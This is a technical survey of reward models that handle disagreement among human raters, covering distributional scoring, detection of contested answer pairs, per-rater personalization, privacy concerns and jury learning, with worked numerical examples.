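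The researchers also tried cautious scoring on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
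| Mean-and-variance, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, both, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of the categorical model's predicted scores reduced the share of pairs in which the harmful answer ranked higher from 25% (47 pairs) to 13% (25 pairs), but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Predicting a distribution helped only with this cautious ranking, and ranking by the mean made the results worse. The method works because an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, such as an article on how to cut down a stop sign, has a wide spread of predicted scores and therefore a very low 1st percentile.

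A developer who knows which standard each label follows can more simply train two reward models and combine their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for cases where nobody recorded the context, such as when raters interpret the same instructions differently.

### Detecting contested pairs

The 2023 experiment couldn't check the predicted spread against real disagreement because HH has only one label per pair. Zhang and colleagues could, because MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several. They also trained on every rater's label, including ties and preference strengths, whereas the 2023 loss uses only the winner. In their model, a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs on B's side. Their loss, a KL divergence,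 penalizes the gap between the predicted and actual shares of raters choosing each label.

Strengths give the model much more to learn from. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in A's favor, and compare a standard deviation of 0.5 with one of 2:

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
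| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

Raters in the first row have weak preferences, while those in the second disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues also account for raters judging similar answers similarly. During training, they treat the two scores in a pair as correlated, with a stronger correlation when more raters called a tie.

A second model, trained for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It classifies the answer as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

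The researchers counted a pair as contested if some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign of a contested pair.

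| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two large ready-made reward models, single score | 0.400 and 0.494 | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-class model | not applicable | 0.648 |

Detection is weak even in the best rows. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are contested. If a model with an AUROC of 0.615 flagged the fifth of pairs that looked most contested, it would catch about a third of the contested ones, compared with a fifth for random flagging, and roughly five out of six of its flags would be false alarms. This assumes that the model's ratings of contested and other pairs follow two equally wide bell curves.

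The single-score models do slightly worse than guessing because they tend to be confident on contested pairs. Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, got the 0.400, which means that a large score gap would have been a better sign of disagreement than a small one. If large gaps were used to predict disagreement, Nemotron would reach 0.600, almost as good as the model trained for the task. A rule chosen after seeing the results isn't reliable, but this one suggests that much of what can be detected is that the two answers are very different.

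With the new training, the mean-and-variance model was about as accurate on MultiPref as Bradley-Terry with majority labels. It picked the raters' preferred answer 66.4% of the time, against 66.3% for Bradley-Terry. When it was trained with the 2023 loss, its accuracy was only 53.3%.

The test itself may explain part of the weakness. Four raters from the 60/40 pool all choose the same response about 16% of the time, so some pairs that would divide a larger group count as agreed. But disagreement also seems hard to predict from text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The predicted variance of an item's ratings correlated with the observed variance at about 0.3 to 0.45. Correlations were highest for hate speech, which had about eleven raters per item instead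 of four or five, so noise in the observed variance is probably part of why the correlations were low.

Variance also mixes up two things, a broad range of opinion and a split into two camps. To separate them, Zhang and Çöltekin define an opposition index:

$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of raters at the low end, high end and middle of the scale. An item scores 1 when half the raters put it at each end, and 0.44 when a third choose each part of the scale. If the two groups in the 60/40 pool put A at opposite ends, it would score 0.8. The models tended to underestimate the index for the items on which raters were most strongly opposed, which are the ones a developer would most want to find.

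An older and simpler approach keeps a single score. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times. The reward model then had to separate the two scores by a wider margin if the ten verdicts agreed, using

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

with $m = 1$ for a unanimous verdict, 0.2 for six against four and 0 for an even split. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation with estimates of how many people would prefer each answer rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote. Ten samples from one language model are also a doubtful substitute for ten people, as Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who only wants more honest win probabilities can also recalibrate an ordinary reward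 model, which is cheaper than any of this.

### What comparisons reveal about the spread

The labels don't determine the standard deviation of 10 for answer A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a constant to all the means leaves every predicted comparison the same, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 25, 0 and −5 with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1 therefore fit the 60/40 pool exactly as well as the original numbers do.

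Shifting or rescaling all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect the choice among its answers, because the order of the means and of every percentile stays the same. It does matter when a developer compares prompts. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier without contradicting any label. A rule such as "flag every answer with a standard deviation above 5" then has no fixed meaning. In practice the network uses the same weights for every prompt, which limits how far the scales can drift, but the labels don't impose this limit.

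With few answers per prompt, the labels may not even show which answer is divisive. Take the pool of careless raters, who all rank the answers A, B, C but click wrongly one time in five. Each answer beats every lower-ranked one 80% of the time. Two very different sets of numbers reproduce this to within half a percentage point:

| Answer | First fit: mean (standard deviation) | Second fit: mean (standard deviation) |
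|---|---|---|
| A | 85 (100) | 0 (0.01) |
| B | 0.84 (1) | −0.84 (1) |
| C | 0 (0.01) | −85 (100) |

The first fit makes A look extremely divisive and the second does the same for C, although these raters never disagree. Comparisons with more answers would rule out some of these fits, but most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so the model has to estimate the spread from similar answers to other prompts.

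Zhang and colleagues' method solves part of the problem by using ties and preference strengths. A slight preference always means a score difference of 0.5 to 1.5, which sets the multiplier. The shares of raters choosing each label also determine how widely the score difference between two answers varies, but not which answer causes the variation.

Fang and colleagues propose a fuller remedy, which is to judge answers one at a time against two fixed thresholds, or anchors. One might be "at least acceptable" and the other "good". If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of raters who put an answer above the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the upper threshold $\tau_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

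$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

If raters' opinions of an answer follow a bell curve, the share who find it acceptable and the share who find it good exactly determine the curve's mean and standard deviation. With the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "good" at 1, an answer that 70% of raters find acceptable and 40% find good has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.29. An answer that 90% find acceptable and 20% find good has a similar mean, 0.60, but a standard deviation of 0.47.

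The experiments are less convincing than the proof. Preference datasets rarely rate answers individually, so Fang and colleagues took scores from another reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge. They used two thresholds to turn each score into a label of low, middle or high. Each answer therefore has one label from one model, which contains no disagreement between people. A spread fitted to these labels partly measures how hard it is to predict that model's label from the text.

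The anchors improved the reward models in most tests. Without them, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. With them, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 71.7% for Bradley-Terry to between 78.4% and 82.1% for models trained on MultiPref. But the anchors also transfer information from strong existing models, which could raise accuracy even if the spread is meaningless. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy rose by half a point to about two points for models trained on HelpSteer3, but two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref did worse than Bradley-Terry, one by about a point and the other by three.

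The anchored model also chose better from several answers when it ranked them more cautiously, by a lower percentile, though a reward model again judged the choices. A developer who wants the spread to represent disagreement among people should collect threshold judgments from several raters per answer. HelpSteer2's individual scores from 1 to 5 already contain these judgments, since each score shows which thresholds the answer passed.

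### Several peaks

A bell curve has one peak, in the middle, so for answer A it makes scores near 2.5 the most likely, although people in the 60/40 pool either like A best or like it least. The categorical model can represent two peaks but needs its levels set in advance. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a diffusion reward model, which needs no preset curve or levels.

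The program uses a method from image generators. During training, it adds a random amount of noise to a real score, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy score and a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one plausible score. The program repeats this 32 times. If the training data contained the 60/40 pool's individual scores for A, about 19 of the 32 results should be high and 13 low.

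The researchers argue that human ratings have several peaks. In HelpSteer2, 43% of answers had helpfulness scores at least two points apart, 28% had scores in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high scores. But with three to five raters per answer, a distribution with a single peak can produce similar numbers. Suppose 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% of people would give an answer the five scores from lowest to highest. If three people were chosen at random, their scores would be at least two points apart 42% of the time, have a gap between them (an unused score between two used ones) 24% of the time, and include both a low score (the bottom two) and a high one (the top two) 28% of the time. The HelpSteer2 figures are therefore compatible with two camps of raters, but also with a single peak.

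The model's predictions follow human disagreement to some extent. Wang and colleagues found that it predicted several peaks for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness scores differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose scores differed by at least two, and 63.2% of those with both low and high scores. By these figures, an answer with a multi-peaked prediction has about a 53% chance of having scores at least two points apart, compared with 43% for answers overall.

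They also compared the predicted distributions with raters' actual scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 for the model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model beat the baseline by this measure but did slightly worse by two others. These comparisons show that the predictions adapt to the answer. Showing that extra peaks matter would require a comparison with a bell curve that also adapts.

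A second version of the model trains on pairs, and its peaks are harder to trust. Pairs come without scores, so the researchers give every preferred answer a target of 0.5 and every rejected answer −0.5. If the 60/40 pool's three pairs occur equally often, the target is 0.5 in 60% of A's comparisons, 70% of B's and 20% of C's. These are the Borda counts again. B's targets have two peaks even though nobody ranks it last, because it sometimes loses to A. An added Bradley-Terry term also affects the training, but it can't supply the missing scores.

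Used as an ordinary reward model, the diffusion model averaged 66.2 across several benchmarks, against 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data and 76.9 for the best single-score model in the comparison, which had far more data. Skipping the 30% of helpfulness pairs with the least certain predictions raised its accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. A single-score model could also skip pairs with close scores, so a fair test would measure how much the distribution improves on that method. When the model had to choose among all the candidates, ranking them by $\mu - 0.4\sigma$ instead of the mean improved results by less than 0.4 points in every setting. In the 60/40 pool, the same rule would switch the choice from A to B, so small average gains can hide large changes on divisive prompts.

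### What to do with a predicted spread

The least risky use is to flag answers for people to review. A developer can send them to more raters or to an expert, as Zhang and Çöltekin suggest, or leave them out of a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used their five-class model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark judged by a language model, and read the 5% ranked most divisive. That was 50 prompts, which a person can read in an afternoon. On 21 of them, one model complied and another refused, and eight were ambiguous requests. Zhang and colleagues did not report how common such prompts are in the rest of WildBench, so it is hard to say how much the ranking helped.

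A chatbot could also ask the user which kind of answer they want. If people disagree about whether a gift recommendation should be long or short, one question settles it for this user. Existing benchmarks discourage such questions. In six of the eight ambiguous cases, one of the models had asked for clarification, and WildBench's judge marked that model down in five of the six. In a separate test, answers that covered several readings of a prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

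Cautious scoring requires the most care because it lets the raters who most dislike an answer determine its score. At the 1st percentile, one rater in a hundred can give an answer a low score even if everyone else loves it. This was desirable in the jailbreak experiment, where the low scores came from a standard of harmlessness. But when scores vary because of taste, cautious scoring favors inoffensive answers. Scores also vary widely when some raters resent a true statement, so a cautious rule may rank an answer that declines to say who won the 2020 election above one that names the winner.

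The main objection to all these models is that a spread of scores doesn't show who disagrees or why. Answer A has the same spread if 40% of raters always dislike it, if every rater dislikes it on 40% of days, or if 40% misread the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues include noisy decisions in their definition of hidden context, so they don't claim that the spread can distinguish these cases.

Separate distributions also don't record which raters like which answers. Suppose the 60/40 pool has a fourth answer, a clumsier version of A that everyone likes slightly less than A. It divides raters just as A does, so its scores might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. All raters prefer A to the clumsier version, but the mean-and-variance model predicts that only 51% do, because it draws the two scores as if they came from different people.

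The same gap limits how well a developer can use a spread to offer users several answers to choose from. A wide spread for A suggests that one answer may not be enough, but it doesn't show that the people who dislike A want B, so the second answer offered could easily be another long one.

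## Predicting each rater's own judgment

An annotator-conditioned model takes information about the rater as an extra input, such as an ID, a few traits or some past labels, and predicts how that rater would judge a pair. If the input identifies which group a rater belongs to, the model can correctly predict all of the 60/40 pool's choices between A and B, while a model that gives each answer a single score for all raters gets at least 40% of them wrong.

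### Ways to describe a rater to a model

The simplest method adds an offset for each rater to a shared score, which improves predicted scores but not predicted choices. Raj found that correcting for these offsets reduces the error even when the reward model's scores are randomly shuffled first. A rater's usual score therefore helps predict their scores even without any information about the answer.

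A positive multiplier for each rater can't change the order of the answers either, and a negative one reverses it, from A, B, C to C, B, A. Forty percent of the raters in the pool rank the answers B, C, A, and no multiplier can produce that order.

In 2022, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a neural network with a separate output for each rater. All raters share the part of the network that reads the text, and each has a final layer that learns only from that rater's labels. This design can represent any difference between raters, but a new rater has no final layer, and a rater with few labels has a poorly trained one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual raters contributed anywhere from 3 to 4,800 labels to GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments.

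A learned rater vector needs less data. The vector is a short list of numbers for each rater that the network receives along with the text, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the network. Raters who make similar choices tend to end up with similar vectors. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends making the shared part of the model much larger than the personal part. A developer can then freeze the shared part and fit only a few numbers for each new person.

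Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces this fitting step with a second network, the encoder. The encoder reads a few pairs that the rater has labeled and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$, which stands for the rater's tastes. The reward model then uses $z$ to score the answers:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

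In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out several weaknesses. Training requires knowing which labels came from the same person, and the encoder needs a fixed number of pairs. The reward model may also learn not to use $z$, a failure called posterior collapse, and then it makes the same predictions for everybody.

### Shared directions and personal weights

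The richest of these designs assumes that people differ mainly in how much they care about a small set of qualities. *LoRe* (2025) writes rater $u$'s score for an answer as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V\, w_u$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the prompt and answer. Each column of $V$ is a reward direction, which turns that list into a score for one quality. The weights $w_u$ record how much the rater cares about each quality. The developer learns $V$ from many raters, then keeps it fixed and estimates only $w_u$ for a new rater.

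Two directions, detail and polish, are enough for the 60/40 pool. Suppose the first group has weights of 10 and 5 on them, and the second has −10 and 5:

| Answer | Detail | Polish | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 15 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups like polish, so both prefer B to C, and they disagree only about detail. If a new rater prefers B to A, they almost certainly belong to the second group, because with a score gap of 10, a member of the first group would make that choice about once in 22,000 comparisons. The model can then predict, without asking, that this rater also prefers C to A. Asking the rater to compare B and C instead would not have shown which group they belong to.

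Real people are less consistent. If each rater clicks on the wrong answer one time in five, the probability that someone who chose B belongs to the second group is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73$$

If the rater chooses the short answer in three such pairs, the probability rises to about 0.98.

LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. With the two directions in the table, A's score could then never fall below B's, so the model would need a third direction that rewards brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal departure, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$. If the shared part is the pool's average, it is 2 for detail and 5 for polish, and the departures on detail are +8 and −12. Setting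 every departure to zero gives all raters the same reward model, so a developer can measure how much the departures contribute.

### Missing identities and few labels

Most preference datasets have few labels per person, and some don't record who gave them. Belay and colleagues deal with the first problem by grouping raters who agree. Their method needs anonymous IDs but no demographic information:

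1. For each pair of raters, compute an agreement score, such as Cohen's kappa, on the items that both labeled.
2. Convert agreement into distance, so that raters who agree are close together, and sort the raters into a few clusters.
3. Settle each item's label within each cluster, usually by majority.
4. Train a model to predict each cluster's label instead of each rater's.

For example, eleven people labeled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, and one of them contributed almost twelve times as many labels as another. With a separate output for each person, the model scored 25.1 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally. With the raters grouped into three clusters, it scored 62.5. Belay and colleagues made this comparison on 15 datasets, and clusters did better on 11.

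However, they scored the models by combining the clusters' predictions and comparing the result with the majority label, so the improvement doesn't show that the models predict dissenting raters' labels any better. The method also requires raters to have judged some of the same items, so it doesn't work on a dataset like PRISM, which has one rater per prompt.

A model that adapts in context reads a few of a new person's labeled pairs as part of its input and predicts their next choice, without fitting anything for that person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a very simple model of this kind can remain wrong about some new types of people even after unlimited examples, if the examples record only which option won. The proof covers only this simple model, although they call the result a fundamental limit of such labels. Under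 their Bradley-Terry assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from enough varied choices.

They address this by also recording response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times are harder to use with chatbot answers because they include reading time, and 356 words take longer to read than 53 regardless of the rater's preference.

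Kalra and colleagues try to learn from many raters' labels without knowing which rater gave which label. For each label, they subtract the representation of the rejected option from that of the preferred one. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and treat those as the shared reward directions. A new user's answers to a few questions determine how much weight each direction gets for that user.

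The anonymous labels have little effect on the directions PCA finds. Reversing a rater's preference between A and B changes the difference from $d$ to $-d$, but PCA works with the products $dd^\top$, which stay the same. The labels affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first. The directions therefore mostly describe how the options differ rather than how people differ. This fits the proof by Saravanan and colleagues that stable disagreement can't be told apart from noise in anonymous choices. The method can still work if people's tastes follow the main differences between the options, because the new user's own answers then show which of those differences matter to them.

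### Results with simulated raters

These models do well with simulated raters. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them judge the same set of answers. In one test, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of the held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. When the model had only one shared direction, allowing negative weights raised accuracy from 51% to 89%. However, the method matched only about half of the users more closely to their own assigned tastes than to another user's.

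Sun and colleagues tested their models on types of simulated people that were not in the training data. Their simple model predicted 78% of these people's choices without response times and 89% with them. For a small GPT-2 language model, the figures were 69% and 88%.

Kalra and colleagues tested their method on control tasks, such as driving a simulated car, where users can disagree about speed, lane choice and the risk of a collision. The method predicted preferences better than VPL and could use any number of answers from a new user. They did not test it on language models.

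Such experiments show that a method can find strong and consistent differences, but the task is easier than it is with real data. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, gave their users distinct tastes and left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent.

### Results with real raters

The gains are much smaller on real raters, and one of the more impressive published results came from a bug. LoRe's published code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a Python list, so a model could recognize the rejected answer by its brackets and quotation marks. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve.

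They then tested their method on 200 raters from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. The ready-made reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and their method predicted 67%. All of that gain came from the shared direction, since removing the personal departures from it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The departures didn't improve predictions even for raters with more than 250 pairs. On PRISM, a rater's own direction predicted that rater's choices no better than the direction of another rater chosen at random.

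The method would have detected large differences in PRISM. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in the data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the language model represents differently.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked more directly for individual differences in PRISM and found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded several features of an answer, especially its length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate well how much weight that person gave each feature. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the average rater improved it by 1.11. The paper also reports that the follow-up study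 PRISM-X found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on one person's data.

Sun and colleagues had more success with 42 people who chose between foods. Given 16 example choices from a group of people who were not in its training data, their model correctly predicted 63.1% of that group's choices, or 70.5% when it was also given response times. But tastes in food may vary more than tastes in chatbot answers, and the model's input included each person's own ratings of the foods.

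People may want different things despite the poor results on chatbot answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models of very different quality, so raters' choices probably depend in large part on quality differences that nearly everyone recognizes. Inconsistent raters also limit how well any model can predict their choices.

With few labels, a personal model may predict less accurately than a shared one, because it can treat a rater's error as a preference. In the pool of careless raters, who click wrongly one time in five, a model that always predicts the shared ranking is right 80% of the time. A model that predicts each person will repeat their last answer to the same question is right only 68% of the time. In the 60/40 pool, where nobody clicks wrongly, predicting the shared ranking is right 60% of the time on A against B, and predicting a repeat of the last answer is right 100% of the time.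 Asking raters the same question more than once can show which pool they resemble.

Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting personal weights to five labels from a new rater made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than using the shared direction. With more labels the difference disappeared, but the personal weights never predicted better. One safeguard is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average, as Raj does. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead keeps the uncertainty in the model, by inferring a distribution over a new user's weights rather than a single best guess.

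### Personalized RewardBench

Benchmarks for individual users are still at an early stage. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. The reward model being tested has to prefer the first.

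Gemini-3-Flash had the best score, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle. It scored 75.51% on society and 72.36% on arts. Guessing would give 50%. These results cover models available by early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The models in the main test received no information about the user, so the 75.94% doesn't measure how well a model understands individuals. Ma and colleagues withheld each user's history by default because adding it in raw form lowered accuracy. They attribute the high scores to an overlap between what one user wants and what people want in general. Differences in general quality may also have raised the scores, since human checkers rated the preferred answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.30 and 4.55.

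VPL scored between 58% and 67% in the three areas, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored between 58% and 61%. This isn't a fair test of VPL either, because VPL normally infers a person's tastes from several labels. The benchmark has one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method.

In another experiment, a separate model first turned the user's history into a list of what the user would probably want from an answer to the new question, and the reward model then used that list to judge the answers. Accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. Past behavior can evidently help, but a model has to work out what it implies for the new question.

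The people who checked these answers were also not the users who asked the questions. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately about how well an answer suits someone else. Reward models trained on such ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human judgments.

### Raters with unusual opinions

An average accuracy can hide large differences between raters. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people rated texts, for example for hate speech or politeness. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to models with a separate output per rater. The researchers compared the prediction error for each rater with how often that rater disagreed with others and how many labels they had given.

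Raters who disagreed more were harder to predict. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with an increase of 0.025 in squared error, as a share of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale that is 250 squared points, enough to raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30. The number of labels made no significant difference. A decrease of one standard deviation in the number of labels was associated with an increase of 0.001 in squared error (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003).

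The study supports the claim that these algorithms, on these datasets, predict ratings more accurately for people with common opinions, but it doesn't establish why. Some dissenters may hold firm views that the models fail to learn because few other raters share them. Others may have clicked carelessly, and no model could have predicted their ratings well. An algorithm that predicts the average rating will almost inevitably make larger errors on dissenters, although the result held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out.

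Lowmanstone and colleagues studied the effect of the number of labels by comparing prolific raters with people who had labeled less, not by removing some of a rater's labels. Prolific raters may differ in other ways, such as working faster, which could hide a benefit from the extra data. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer can stop collecting labels from a particular person without losing accuracy.

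Some researchers suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense if raters are supposed to apply a written standard, but otherwise such guidelines remove the differences between raters that the model was meant to learn.

### Demographic traits and privacy

A developer who has no labels from a new person might predict that person's judgments from age, gender or nationality. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a reward model that uses a rater's background information to set the weights on an answer's features. However, such traits are usually weak predictors for an individual, as Raj found when studying how people use a rating scale.

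Suppose half of the 60/40 pool is over 50, and 70% of the older raters but only 50% of the younger ones prefer A to B. Despite this large gap, a model given only a rater's age can't do better than predicting A for everyone over 50 and guessing for the rest. It would be wrong 40% of the time, the same as if it predicted A for everybody. Asking each rater "A or B?" once would remove the error completely. Traits such as age are more useful for checking whether a model works worse for some groups than for others.

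People's descriptions of their own preferences have similar limits. Chen and colleagues found that participants' stated priorities, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict how much they rewarded long answers. But length counted for less in the ratings of participants who had specifically asked for brevity, even if they had asked in a previous conversation.

Modeling individual raters also raises a privacy problem, because it requires keeping each person's labels together. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines persistent user IDs, preference profiles, numerical scores and several answers per prompt. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM and Community Alignment publish extensive information about each participant alongside their conversations. Even if a random ID replaces a person's name, their conversations about values, together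 with their age and country, may still identify them. The model's estimate of a person can be sensitive too, since a few choices between political or religious answers may reveal beliefs the person never stated.

A developer can reduce these risks by storing the labels separately from the traits, limiting who can link them, and deleting the link after training. Grouping raters into clusters also helps, because the finished model doesn't need a separate record for each person.

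### From individual predictions to one answer

A developer who could predict every rater's ranking perfectly would still have to decide what a shared model should write. For every 100 raters in the 60/40 pool, a perfect model would predict 60 rankings of A, B, C and 40 of B, C, A, the same rankings the developer would get by asking everyone. A majority vote would still favor A, and the Borda count would still favor B.

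If a chatbot can write a different answer for each user, it may not have to choose between answers A and B. But it then needs information about that user, not just about the tastes of the contractors who labeled the training data. Adapting to the user is also wrong for some questions. A model may correctly predict that a rater who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will prefer the answer that names him, but this doesn't justify giving the user a false answer.

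Other decisions apply to everyone, such as a chatbot's default style or its policy on election questions. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the main statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate, which could be the average person's utility, a subgroup's, each individual's, or an aggregate robust to differences between people. The developer could also have a panel of predicted raters vote, but would then have to decide which raters to include.

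## Deciding by a jury of modelled raters

Jury learning requires the designer to state whose predicted judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Jury Learning* for classifiers, such as those that flag toxic comments online. The designer decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury and how many seats each kind gets, and a model predicts how such people would vote. The list of seats then defines the reference evaluator in writing.

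*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses the term "LLM jury" differently, to mean a panel of language models that grade text but don't represent particular people.

### From seats to a verdict

The procedure has six steps:

1. The designer allots the seats, twelve by default. A seat can go to a particular rater or to anyone with certain traits, such as a Black woman.
2. For each seat, the system draws a matching rater at random from the people who labeled the dataset.
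3. A model predicts how each of these raters would label the new item.
4. The system takes the majority of the predicted labels or, if the labels are scores, their mean.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new draws, 100 times in the main study.
6. It reports the median jury's verdict and the share of juries that decided differently.

People who share a trait often disagree, so a single jury could give an unusual verdict. Taking the median across many juries reduces that risk and also limits the effect of the model being wrong about a few jurors. It doesn't help if the model is wrong about most of them, because that error affects every jury. If 85% of juries call a comment toxic, that figure measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn, not the probability that the verdict is right.

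The jury's makeup can depend on the item. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats are permanent and the other six go to women when a post contains "#metoo" and to Black raters when it contains "#blm".

The jury's decision can also depend on how its scores are combined. Raters in the toxicity study used a scale from 0 to 4, and a comment counted as toxic if the jury's mean score was at least 1. On a jury of twelve, a comment would therefore count as toxic if three jurors gave it a 4 and nine gave it a 0, whereas a majority vote would find it not toxic.

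### Twelve seats for the 60/40 pool

Suppose the designer can allot the twelve seats on a jury directly to the two camps in the 60/40 pool, and the model predicts everyone correctly. If the larger camp gets seven seats and the smaller one five, the jury prefers A to B. If each gets six, the jury ties, and if the larger camp gets five and the smaller one seven, the jury prefers B. The seven-to-five split is closest to the pool's proportions, since 60% of twelve is 7.2.

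Gordon and colleagues also search for a counterfactual jury, which is the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ has now and $p_k^*$ is the number after the change, the search minimizes

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while keeping the total at twelve and requiring the opposite verdict. Moving one seat from the seven-to-five jury only produces a tie, so the answer is five to seven, at a cost of 2² + 2² = 8. For B against C no counterfactual jury exists, because every rater prefers B. The search therefore shows the designer which verdicts depend on who sits on the jury.

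Designers usually know raters' traits and not their opinions, which makes seats much less powerful. Suppose again that half the pool is over 50, and that 70% of the older raters and 50% of the younger ones prefer A. Random draws then give these results:

| Seats | Juries for A | Ties | Juries for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve older raters | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Six older, six younger | 67% | 18% | 15% |
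| Twelve younger raters | 39% | 23% | 39% |

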